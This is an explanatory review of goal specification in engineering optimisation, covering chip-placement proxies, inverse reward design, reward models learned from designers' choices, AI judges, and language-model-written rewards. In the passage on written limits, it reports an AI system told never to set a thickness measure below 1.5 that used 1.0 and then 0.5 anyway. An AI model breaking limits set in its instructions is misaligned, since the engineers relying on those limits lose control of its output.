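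A threshold solves this easily. If both scores must be at least 0.3, only the balanced bracket qualifies. The engineer could also replace each score with its square root, so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high score by the same amount. The balanced bracket then scores 0.63 and wins for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. But this requires the engineer to describe the shape of a curve, which is probably harder than naming a minimum.

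### A vehicle that doesn't touch the ground

*Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nobody knows the exact weights on the objectives. Its example is a tracked vehicle with six adjustable dimensions. The designer wants a small overhang at the back, a short vehicle, a large area of track on the ground and a tight turning circle. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of positive weights at random, favouring no objective over the others, and found the best design for each set.

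With car-like steering, all the formulas were linear and the 1,000 sets of weights led to only five designs. One was best for 50.5% of the weights, and the others for 18.6%, 16.1%, 12.1% and 2.7%. The underbody was always either 34 or 132 inches long, the shortest and longest allowed, because a linear formula has its best value at a corner of the permitted range, though other points may tie with it. Under the study's formulas, the long vehicle is best whenever the weight on track area exceeds the weight on turning plus about 0.9 times the weight on length. A tiny change in the weights near that threshold can make the best vehicle eight feet longer, while even a large change far from it may have no effect.

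With tank-style steering, the formula for the turning circle was curved and the best design changed smoothly with the weights. Better knowledge of the weights was more useful in this case. When Liu and colleagues cut the variance of the weights by four-fifths, the spread of the best designs fell by 88%, compared with 52% for car-like steering.

They suggest that a distribution like this shows a decision maker which designs are "robustly favored". The most popular design is a warning against relying on that. Its underbody is 34 inches long and its axle mounts are inset by 15 inches, so by the study's own formula the area of track on the ground is

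14 × (34 − 2 × 15 − 4) = 0 square inches

The optimised vehicle's tracks don't touch the ground. The study required only that the contact area not be negative, and the optimiser set it to zero. Trying more weights could not reveal the problem, because the same minimum contact area was missing whatever the weights. The flaw doesn't affect the statistical method that the example was meant to demonstrate, but an engineer who checked only whether the answer was stable would have accepted the design.

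### Chip placement

The most thoroughly studied version of this problem is in chip design. Designers have to decide where to put a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories. They want the chip to be fast and small and to use little power, but they can measure this only after software has placed the smaller components and routed the wires, which can take hours. A program that tries thousands of layouts needs a quicker score, so it optimises a proxy.

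In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement learning method for this in *Nature*, later called AlphaChip. As *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it, the program places the macros one at a time, a separate step positions the smaller components, and the program then receives a reward based on measures such as wirelength and congestion. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the public version with

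proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where density measures how tightly the components are packed, congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and a lower cost is better.

They ranked 30 layouts of one processor by proxy cost and compared that ranking with the rankings by final results. Their measure is essentially the same as the trajectory alignment coefficient, where 0 means no relation. It was 0.40 for the length of the finished wiring, 0.32 for power, 0.05 for the worst timing fault (how late the latest signal arrives) and 0.09 for the total lateness of all signals. A value of 0.05 means that, given two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had the smaller worst timing fault only about 53% of the time.

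For a larger processor called BlackParrot, the proxy was worse than useless:

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, an older search method | 0.878 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 868 |
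| Human experts | 1.263 | 322 |

In the most extreme of nine test cases, the human experts had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. When Cheng and colleagues repeated this case with a newer manufacturing technology, the layout with the lowest proxy cost came third of six on timing. But for the two larger circuits, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. The experts' layouts also scored worse on the proxy because of congestion that turned out not to matter much. With the newer technology, their wires fitted about as well as AlphaChip's. NACA's engineers had found a similar fault in their draft requirement for the slow oscillation.

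In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) had replied to an earlier version of this study, which also found weak correlations. They pointed out that most of the correlations were at least positive, and that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real target. They also said they had never meant the proxy to predict area, which they treated as a hard constraint. They objected that the study used one circuit in an outdated technology and counted only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9.

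An optimiser makes its final choice among layouts that all have a low proxy cost, so agreement in that range is what matters, even though leaving out bad layouts tends to lower a correlation. The later figures, from a newer technology, improved for wirelength and power but fell from 0.20 to 0.05 for the worst timing fault.

Goldie and colleagues have better evidence from a blind comparison in 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts for 20 blocks of Google's AI chips by their final measures, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial tools. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in three more generations of those chips. The blocks are secret, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

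The two sets of results may be compatible, because optimising a weak proxy can still produce good candidates if someone measures the finished layouts before choosing one. Google's chip designers apparently insisted on something like this, since Goldie and colleagues write that it took a long time to win their trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics.

### Why shorter wires don't make a faster chip

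Total wirelength is a faulty objective partly because it is a sum, while a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows. An optimiser can reduce the total by shortening a hundred wires even if it lengthens one crucial wire and slows the chip.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six automatic placers on 20 circuits and took the layouts through to final results. One placer, AutoDMP, produced wires 5% shorter than those of a standard open-source tool, but its worst timing fault was 20% larger and its total lateness 54% larger, the poorest results of the six. Another, the placer described in *MaskPlace* (2022), left the macros much further apart, with 68% more wirelength between them than the standard tool, but had the least total lateness of all.

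*BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) found that longer wiring went with more total lateness (a correlation of 0.65) but had little to do with the worst timing fault (0.10), as one would expect if the sum is to blame. Wirelength is therefore a fair proxy for total lateness but a poor one for the worst fault.

Researchers know this and mostly optimise wirelength anyway. *See it to Place it* (2026) gives two reasons: many academic test circuits lack the files needed to calculate timing and power, and final results mix the effects of placement with those of every later step. Even wirelength can mislead if a program measures it too early. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared several versions of its own placer and found that those with shorter wirelength for the macros alone tended to have longer wirelength in the finished chip (a correlation of −0.47). An estimate made after placing the smaller components correlated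 moderately with the final wirelength, averaging 0.52 within each circuit.

In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) looked for the earliest point at which a measurement becomes trustworthy. Across ten circuits, wirelength had an average correlation of −0.03 with the final worst timing fault. The correlation was 0.05 for a timing estimate made before routing, but 0.86 for one made after a rough first routing. This later estimate took 12 minutes instead of 3.7 hours. They trained a model to predict these later estimates from a layout, then had a placer optimise the predictions alongside wirelength and density. On five circuits the model had not seen, this reduced the worst fault by 22% and total lateness by 51% compared with a standard tool.

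With the better proxy, the real timing of one circuit improved for about 20 steps of fine-tuning, then began to worsen after step 22 as the layout became unlike those the model had learned from. The harm was slight, but the search had begun to go wrong in the same way as it did with the three brackets. *DiversePlace* (2026) takes a different precaution by keeping several quite different layouts with short wires, so that engineers can choose among them once they have better measurements.

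Tacit goals had little to do with these failures. Chip engineers could say from the start what they wanted, but they had no quick way to measure it. A designer who wants a chair to look dependable may struggle both to describe that goal and to measure it quickly and, unlike the engineers, has no final measurement to reveal a bad proxy.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Another approach is to accept that the stated reward will be faulty and build a machine that allows for this. The driving program by He and Dragan did so by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, a method that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The method's main assumption is that designers choose a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind. The reward may not be a useful guide in other situations.

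To turn this into a calculation, let φ stand for the attributes of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the designer's own test situations. If the true weights are w, that behaviour is really worth w·φ. The method assumes that

P(stated reward | w) = exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The machine then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this by how plausible each w was beforehand. Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impractical because it means working out the best behaviour for every possible reward, so the researchers approximate it.

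Suppose the engineer wrote the stated reward while looking at steel brackets that all scored about 80 for fatigue life. The same bracket from that set would score highest under the true weights and the stated ones. The stated reward is therefore no evidence of whether the engineer cares about fatigue life, and if the machine assigned the two possibilities equal probability beforehand, it should still do so.

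The machine then has to choose a bracket without knowing which weights are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a cautious rule that picks the option with the best worst case. Depending on the weights, A is worth 70 or 74, B 83.3 or 66, and C 97 or 59. The worst cases are 70, 66 and 59, so the machine picks A, although nobody told it that fatigue life matters.

The researchers tested this in a simulated world in which a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, so the stated reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises that reward as written may drive straight through lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. They did worse if a classifier had first sorted all terrain into the familiar types.

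The cautious rule has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. The choice also depends on what the machine compares each option with. If it minimises how far its chosen bracket could fall short of the best one available, it would pick B, which could be 13.7 points short, compared with 15 for C and 27 for A.

A more basic limit is that the true reward has to be among those the machine can represent. The machine can't infer a preference about fatigue life if it has no information related to it, and it can't infer preferences that don't fit a weighted sum. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes follow no particular pattern, but most people in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment made the same mistake of forgetting that rewards add up.

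*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that the machine also learns too little from a single stated reward. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the flight she wants, a direct daytime one for $7. Overnight flights never caused a problem while she was testing, so she forgot to penalise them. Inverse reward design can infer that the $7 flight was her favourite, but not whether she would prefer a $6 overnight flight or an $8 daytime one.

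Their remedy is to have the program offer Alice two reward functions that would lead to those two flights, and she picks the one with the better result. In simulations with 100 flights and 20 attributes, a series of these small questions led to better choices in new situations than a single fully written reward function did. However, the simulated designers answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret their answers. A real designer might find some comparisons hard, especially between reward functions that differ in many ways at once, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which the designer sets the weights of only a few attributes at a time.

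## Learning the goal from judgements of designs

Alice had to write a reward function for flights before the program could ask her to choose between results. Reward modelling removes that first step. People only judge examples, and a machine works out a reward function from their judgements.

Leike and colleagues describe training a program and a reward model at the same time. The program tries things, the user gives feedback on some of the results, and the reward model learns to predict that feedback. The reward model scores everything else the program does, and the program learns to score well. The user never has to explain how to get a good result or work out which of the program's many actions led to one. A designer training a program to draw brackets would only have to say which brackets were better.

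### When judging is harder than making

One of the approach's two assumptions is that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn what others want, and that machines have learned other fuzzy concepts from labelled examples, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

People can struggle to infer someone's goal from their judgements. In Morris and colleagues' study, observers who watched someone make 100 choices still knew that person's weights less well, on average, than the person did. A statistical model can do better, since weights fitted to experts' judgements usually predicted their new judgements better than the experts' own stated weights did. The comparison with cats and dogs also makes the task look slightly easier than it is, because nearly everyone agrees on which animals are cats, but people may disagree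 about which chairs look dependable.

The other assumption is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Much of design fits this assumption. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it, though few could design a comfortable one. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a one-word answer can be as hard as finding it.

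Fatigue is a more awkward exception for engineers, because a crack may start at a flaw too small to see. Two brackets can look identical even though one will last 600,000 load cycles and the other 60,000. A machine that applies ten cycles per second needs almost 17 hours to reach 600,000, and a designer can draw a new bracket in much less time.

Making a bracket that lasts still seems harder than testing whether one does, because the maker has to get it right and then test it too. But this supports the assumption that evaluation is easier than production only if "evaluation" includes laboratory tests and calculations. People can't teach a reward model about fatigue by comparing pictures of brackets, however good their judgement is.

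Leike and colleagues suggest that programs trained earlier could help people evaluate the work of later ones. For example, a program could simulate the load on a bracket and mark where a crack would start. The designer would then depend on that program using the correct loads.

Experts can't see some qualities of a design, such as how well an ad will attract clicks. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study that found no positive correlation between how much professional designers liked an ad and how often people clicked on it. A reward model trained on those designers' choices could have learned their preferences perfectly and still been no help in finding ads that people click.

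### From choices to scores

Most systems ask people to compare designs because this is easier than giving each one a score. The program shows two designs, records which one the person prefers, and repeats this with other pairs. It then needs a way to turn the choices into a reward function. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

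This is the formula from the paper-towel study applied to two options. It implies that the odds of choosing A over B are exp(R(A) − R(B)), so they depend only on the difference between the scores.

Suppose ten engineers compare brackets A and B, and eight prefer A. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so the gap between the scores is ln 4 = 1.39. If six of the ten prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.41. The gap between A and C is therefore 1.79, and the odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6. The model predicts a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that an engineer would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them.

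With more comparisons, the gaps won't add up exactly, so a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If all ten engineers prefer A to B, a bigger gap between the two scores always fits better, so the software needs a starting assumption that favours moderate scores.

To score a bracket that nobody has judged, the reward model has to base the score on something about the design. It can use a weighted sum of attributes, with weights fitted to the judgements. It can also use a neural network that takes in a picture, so nobody has to list the attributes, which is the main attraction for tacit goals. If the student with the sugar bowl responded to some proportion he couldn't name, a network might learn it from his choices.

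The model's scores can make contradictory preferences look like indifference. If a designer compares each pair of brackets once and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit gives all three the same score, as it would for a designer who doesn't care which bracket they get.

### Choosing the next pair

A designer won't make thousands of comparisons, so the program has to choose its questions well. Design tools often do this with preferential Bayesian optimisation. After each choice the designer makes, the program updates an estimated score for every possible design and the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar designs have similar scores, so the estimates are fairly certain for designs close to those the person has judged and uncertain for the rest.

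One rule for choosing the next pair, which Iwai and colleagues build on, is to show the two designs whose better member has the highest expected score. For designs A and B, that is

m + Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ)

where m is B's estimated score, Δ is how much higher A's estimate is, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the bell curve there.

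Suppose the designer's favourite so far has an estimated score of 5. The program could show it beside a near copy that also has an estimate of 5, with a σ of only 0.1. The better of the two then has an expected score of 5.04. Or the program could show it beside a very different design with an estimate of 4.5 and a σ of 2, which gives

4.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.39 = 5.57

(using unrounded values). The program shows the unfamiliar design, even though its estimate is lower, because it has a 40% chance of being better than the favourite.

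### Warm photographs and car wheels

Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, tested a version of this called Meta-PO, which also learns from earlier users. People adjusted photographs to look "warm", "cold" or "vintage", for example, and decided for themselves what the word meant. Each photograph had 12 settings, such as contrast and the amount of red in the shadows. Participants picked the best of 25 versions in each of 15 rounds and marked the point at which they were satisfied.

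The 36 participants were in three groups of 12. The first group used the method without anyone else's data, and their choices then served as the data from earlier users for the other two groups. Meta-PO gives more weight to the models of earlier users that fit the new user's choices, then phases out all the earlier models as it learns more about the new user.

| | No earlier users | Earlier users with the same themes | Earlier users with different themes |
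|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a satisfactory photograph | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| Average rounds needed in those trials | 9.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The averages leave out the trials in which people were never satisfied, so they probably understate the benefit. In a smaller test, ten people adjusted the lighting in a virtual living room, and the average fell from 6.9 rounds to 4.1.

Few of these people could have written a formula for "warm" in terms of 12 settings, yet nearly all got a result they liked in a few minutes. Strangers' choices helped, which suggests that people partly agree on what the word means. But this was an easy case for learning from judgements, because everything that matters about a photograph's colours is visible in the photograph. People also said only that they were satisfied, and they might have liked another version more.

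Car wheels are closer to engineering. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) described a wheel spoke with nine numbers, which gave 2,450,000 combinations. They removed the many combinations whose spokes missed the hub or stuck out past the rim, along with any for which a stress calculation failed, and had 30,502 left. They then trained a neural network to describe the remaining spokes with five numbers instead of nine.

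Forty people used both versions. They saw four wheels at a time and made 20 choices for each of ten target wheels. With the five-number version, more of the suggested wheels had a valid shape, and people got closer to the target for eight of the ten. In simulations, using fewer numbers without first removing the bad wheels made the search worse.

However, participants were matching a wheel shown on the screen. The study shows that choices can steer a search towards a known goal, but not that they can capture a tacit one. Owaki and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that real designers' goals often change.

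The screening also set no minimum strength. It kept any shape for which the software could calculate the stress, and it left out fatigue, impacts and cornering loads. Owaki and colleagues did not intend it to certify real wheels. If a company used such a tool without further tests, a wheel that would crack within a year could pass the screening and please the person choosing.

### How the question changes the answer

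A reward model learns from people's answers, which can depend on how the question is asked. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking. Each of 360 people used one of them, either to improve computer-written summaries of news articles or to adjust the colours of photographs. Some rated one result at a time on a slider, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked several. The most flexible version let people place several results on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties allowed.

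People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than people who chose between two. Those who had to rank several results without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who used the flexible scale, which suggests that people forced to rank results sometimes have no preference between them.

Ou and colleagues recommend the flexible scale and report that it led to higher scores than every other method in both tasks. Their detailed results support this for photographs but not for text, where the scale reliably outscored only the single slider, and choosing between two results led to higher learned scores than the scale did. Learned scores are also a doubtful basis for comparison, because many reward functions fit the same choices and their scores have no common unit. People were about equally satisfied with the flexible scale and the simple choice between two.

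The study also gives an idea of how much careless judging there may be. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people but kept only 360. One reason for exclusion was answering too quickly, such as in under three seconds for a summary. A company that trained a reward model on data from all 635 would have trained it partly on hasty answers.

Most of these methods also assume that a person's preferences stay the same throughout. The train designer who proposed a hole in the floor and then found the idea disgusting would have contradicted his earlier answers, and the program would have treated the difference as random error. A program could give older answers less weight, but it would then need more new ones.

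### AI systems as judges

Some researchers now use AI judges, which don't get tired, to evaluate designs. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) uses topology optimisation, which calculates where to put a limited amount of material in a block to make the part as stiff as possible. The results often look organic, but the method has no setting for a particular style. The designer asked once, in words, for a structure that branched like a tree. One AI model then looked at pictures of each result and changed the optimiser's settings, while another scored the results from 1 to 5 for branching.

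The system did ten runs for a phone stand and ten for a beam, making four revisions in each run. Four people later scored the same pictures.

| | Phone stand | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one design that met the designer's request | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score from the AI judge | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| Average score from people | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Same score from two people | 40–66% | 40–46% |
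| Same score from the AI judge and a person | 32% | 20% |

Without pictures or a record of earlier attempts, only one of the ten phone-stand runs succeeded, so the feedback clearly helped. But the judge was less reliable than its average scores suggest. For the beam, its scores agreed with individual people's slightly less often than expected by chance, partly because it gave middling scores to designs that people thought were poor. The models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

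Stewart and colleagues left the designer's preference in words and didn't fit a reward model to anyone's choices. The judge scored designs only on branching. In one successful run, the system cut the material from 15% of the block to 2%, which would normally make a stand much less stiff, but the score didn't penalize this.

Trained raters provide a better standard for an AI judge. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two doctoral students with experience in computer-aided design compared 180 computer-generated parts with the parts they were supposed to reproduce, and decided whether each pair showed the same design. AI judges agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. But when the students agreed, their verdict matched a strict geometric test only 76% of the time. Both the students and the AI judges seem to have missed differences that a measurement would catch.

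An AI judge may also assess something other than the criterion it was given. *VisionQ* (2026) tested AI judges on comparing the outputs of computer-vision methods, such as processed photographs, on a named criterion. The best judge agreed with experts 69% of the time, compared with 32% for guessing, but naming the criterion helped very little. The study didn't test engineering designs, but if the same thing happens with them, an engineer who asks for separate verdicts on a bracket's lightness and ease of repair may get the same overall impression twice.

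In *BrickBench*, Kulits, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of evaluation. They asked AI agents to design LEGO models from 300 written descriptions. Software checked whether the bricks connected, whether any overlapped, and whether the model would stand up. An AI judge compared pairs of models for design quality, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its choices into ratings. The judge saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first.

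The best agents produced a valid model almost every time and met about 95% of the requirements in the descriptions. But when people saw an agent's model beside a human designer's, they identified the human's in 323 of 360 comparisons. So the agents could satisfy nearly everything the researchers had written down or coded, but their models still lacked something that people noticed. Recognising a human design isn't quite the same as preferring it, but the AI judge also found much bigger differences between agents in design than in validity.

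### Unfamiliar designs and unreadable rewards

A reward model can give very inaccurate scores to designs unlike those people have judged. Suppose a designer compares brackets with walls between 3 and 6 mm thick and always prefers the thicker one. A weighted sum fitted to those choices gives its highest score to the thickest wall the software allows, even if that is 60 mm. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning often performs poorly outside its training examples, though they don't think this refutes their first assumption.

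The best defence is to keep asking the designer to judge new designs. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the program would treat a 60 mm wall as very uncertain and probably show one to the designer, who would reject it. Leike and colleagues train the reward model and the program together for a similar reason, so that people judge what the program is currently producing. This works well for faults that people can see. But if the walls were too thin to survive a year of vibration, the designer might miss the fault and approve the bracket, which would reinforce the reward model's error.

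Engineers may not be able to spot the problem by reading the reward model, because a learned reward can be as hard to put into words as the standard it copies. This can limit an advantage that Leike and colleagues see in separating the goal from the program's behaviour, which is that anyone who understands the reward model knows what the program is trained to achieve.

Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, used a fairly simple form of reward, a quadratic formula, for assigning COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 hospitals and temporary facilities. The formula has a term for each quantity and each pair of quantities. There are 9 × 23 = 207 quantities for the patients alone, so it can have more than 21,000 coefficients. An official would learn very little from reading them about whether the formula gives the largest county an advantage.

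Engineers can make parts of a learned model easier to understand. Owaki and colleagues trained one of their five numbers to track stiffness, stress or weight, so that a designer could, for example, restrict the search to lighter wheels. The other four still had no clear meaning. Engineers could also study the reward model as Hammond studied clinicians, by having it score thousands of designs and fitting a weighted sum to the scores. The weights would summarise the model usefully wherever the weighted sum predicted its scores well.

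### Written limits and learned taste

Engineers can write down the requirements they know how to measure and learn the rest of the reward function from judgements of designs. This fits the evidence from aircraft, where engineers found acceptable levels for many qualities but no formula for how good an aircraft was overall.

Iwai and colleagues did this for banner ads. The designer's choices determined what counted as attractive, and a separate model predicted how many people would click. The program chose each pair by multiplying the expected score of the better design by the probability that both designs met a minimum click rate. In the earlier example, suppose the pair with the unfamiliar design has a 30% chance of meeting the minimum and the pair with the near copy has a 90% chance. The products are 5.57 × 0.3 = 1.7 and 5.04 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the program now shows the pair with the near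 copy.

Eleven professional ad designers tried the system, making 50 choices for each ad at about four seconds per choice. On each of four questions about it, either seven or nine answered favourably. One complained that the version without the click requirement kept producing "ridiculously bad ones". These are opinions about using the tool, and the researchers had told the designers that the click model was validated. Nobody published the ads to see whether people clicked on them.

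Masti and colleagues treat the written part more strictly. Their program learns the objective from pairwise choices but keeps all the original constraints, such as the capacity of each hospital, so it can't recommend a plan that breaks any of them. They tested it only with simulated users, whose preferences came from a mathematical formula.

Strict enforcement matters because an AI system may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. Stewart and colleagues told their system never to set one measure of minimum thickness below 1.5. In one run it used 1.0 and then 0.5 before taking the rule into account. A check in the optimiser's code would have prevented this.

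A limit also protects only against the faults it covers. The stability test by Kulits and colleagues treats connected bricks as one solid object and ignores how tightly they grip each other, so a model that would really sag or fall apart can pass. Likewise, if an engineer set no limit for a bracket's fatigue life, comparing more pictures would not help, because pictures don't show fatigue life.

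## Stating goals in ordinary language to AI models

An engineer who asks a colleague for "a light, cheap bracket to hold this pump" doesn't need to add that it shouldn't crack within a month, because the colleague knows what brackets are for. An ordinary optimiser lacks this background knowledge. Language models have learned a good deal of it from human writing, so someone can give one an incomplete description of a goal and still have a fair chance of getting what they meant.

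People are bad at listing all their objectives and at expressing them as a formula. If they state their goals in ordinary language, an AI model might add the objectives they forgot and write the formula.

### A language model as the reward function

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained programs without writing a reward formula. They used answers from GPT-3, an early language model, to set the rewards. Each prompt (the text given to the model) described the task, what the user wanted, and what the program had just done. GPT-3 then answered whether the program had done what the user wanted, and the program received a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

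In one task, a program had to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". GPT-3 received three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no for the style, with a short explanation. Its labels for new negotiations matched the researchers' definitions of the styles 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a conventional model trained on the same three examples. Programs trained on GPT-3's labels negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, and those trained on the researchers' definitions did so 84% of the time.

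Kwon and colleagues then asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, possibly one of their own, such as "polite". Each person picked three negotiations, said whether each one showed the style, and explained why. The participants later rated the program trained on their answers 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for a program trained on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. A program trained to do the opposite is easy to outscore, so this shows only that GPT-3's interpretation roughly matched what people wanted.

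Explaining a judgment about one example is easier than defining "stubborn", and it gives the model more information than a choice without an explanation. But yes-or-no rewards can't express how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. A negotiator who is slightly too agreeable gets the same reward of zero as one who gives everything away.

### Reward functions written by a model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code for 29 simulated robot tasks, such as passing an object from one hand to another. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's code, then wrote 16 reward functions. Software trained a simulated robot on each one, picked the best function, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each term in that function had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more. The process ran for five rounds from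 each of five fresh starts, producing 400 reward functions per task.

The best AI-written reward functions did at least as well as the human-written ones on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). The average improvement was 52%, after adjusting for the tasks' different scales. The human-written functions were a strong baseline because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them, and the training settings had been tuned to suit them.

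The software needed a measure of success to pick the best function in each round, and people had already written one. On 20 of the tasks, this measure recorded only whether the robot had succeeded. The experiment therefore did not compare how well people and GPT-4 can state a goal. GPT-4 was better at reward shaping, but only after a long search, and its first attempts were worse than the human ones.

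Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them. In support of this, GPT-4 did better when it started from a human-written reward function, even a poor one. The people who wrote faulty rewards for Hungry-Thirsty also knew the goal and the relevant facts.

The human measure of success could miss qualities that people easily saw. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and told GPT-4 in words what to improve. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred the new version, which ran a little more slowly but looked safer and steadier.

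Designers of a new product may have no measure of success to guide a search. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well a newer model, Gemini 3, could work from a description alone. The tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling vehicles on a highway. Each task had two hidden reward functions, which Gemini 3 had to reproduce in one of two ways.

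In the first method, a language model read the description and wrote the reward function directly. In the second, two language models, one playing the person with the goal and the other an interviewer, agreed on a few measurable attributes. A program then generated pairs of outcomes that differed in at most two attributes, Gemini 3 judged which outcome better matched the description, and the program fitted weights to those judgments.

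The table gives the trajectory alignment coefficient (1 means complete agreement) for an insulin reward that put the patient's health first.

| Description | Gemini 3 wrote the formula | Gemini 3 judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | not tested |
| Like one a careful person might write | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Written by a model that had seen the hidden formula | 0.21 | 0.84 |

When Gemini 3 wrote the formula itself, it did hardly better with an extremely detailed description than with none. But the descriptions must have contained most of the information it needed, because it judged pairs well when given them. The information was lost when Gemini 3 turned the words into a formula. People have a similar weakness, since they express exchange rates more accurately when they choose between particular trades.

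Judging pairs also did better in most of the other comparisons, though not for one of the highway rewards. Each figure averages only three runs, and some varied a lot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared rankings of 500 runs rather than training programs on the new rewards. Two rankings that mostly agree can still differ on the few best runs, which matter most in optimisation. Language models wrote all the descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether people can write equally good ones.

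### Games that people invent

Some evidence suggests that people can describe quite elaborate goals in ordinary language. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and asked them to invent a game for one player. People described any setup, how to play and how to score. The researchers translated each description by hand into a program that calculates a score from someone's play.

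The researchers kept 98 games and left out only six for being unclear or incomplete. To check the programs, they ran them on recordings of the inventors playing. In 56 of the 98 cases, the inventor did everything the program required at some point in the recording, and in 86 at least part of it. The rest may have missed their throws or not tried to play properly, so these figures don't show how many translations were wrong.

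A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals for a game in which players launch a ball at bins, boxes and conveyor belts. This time a language model drafted the programs and the researchers corrected them. People also set the points. One gave 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyors without touching a portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin, and −5 for hitting the portal. A ball that hits the portal and lands in the bin scores 10 − 5 = 5, the same as one that clears the conveyors but misses the bin.

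If a designer's weights made two such different results equal, we could ask whether the designer really valued them equally. A designer who recognises a good chair already has a standard and has to describe it accurately. An invented game has no earlier standard for its points to get wrong, because writing the rules creates the goal.

The researchers also required scoring in the first study and objectively measurable goals in the second, which ruled out games such as making the room look cheerful. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal like doing well in school. Their results show that people can put a many-part goal into words when its parts are concrete things like balls and bins. Many engineering requirements are similarly concrete, but some, such as "looks dependable", are not.

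### What a prompt leaves unsaid

People rely on language models to meet requirements they leave out of their prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then wrote prompts that included only some of these requirements and checked whether the models' answers met the rest.

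Models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Engineering has many conditional requirements like these. For example, a pump's bracket needs protection from salt only if the pump is going on a ship.

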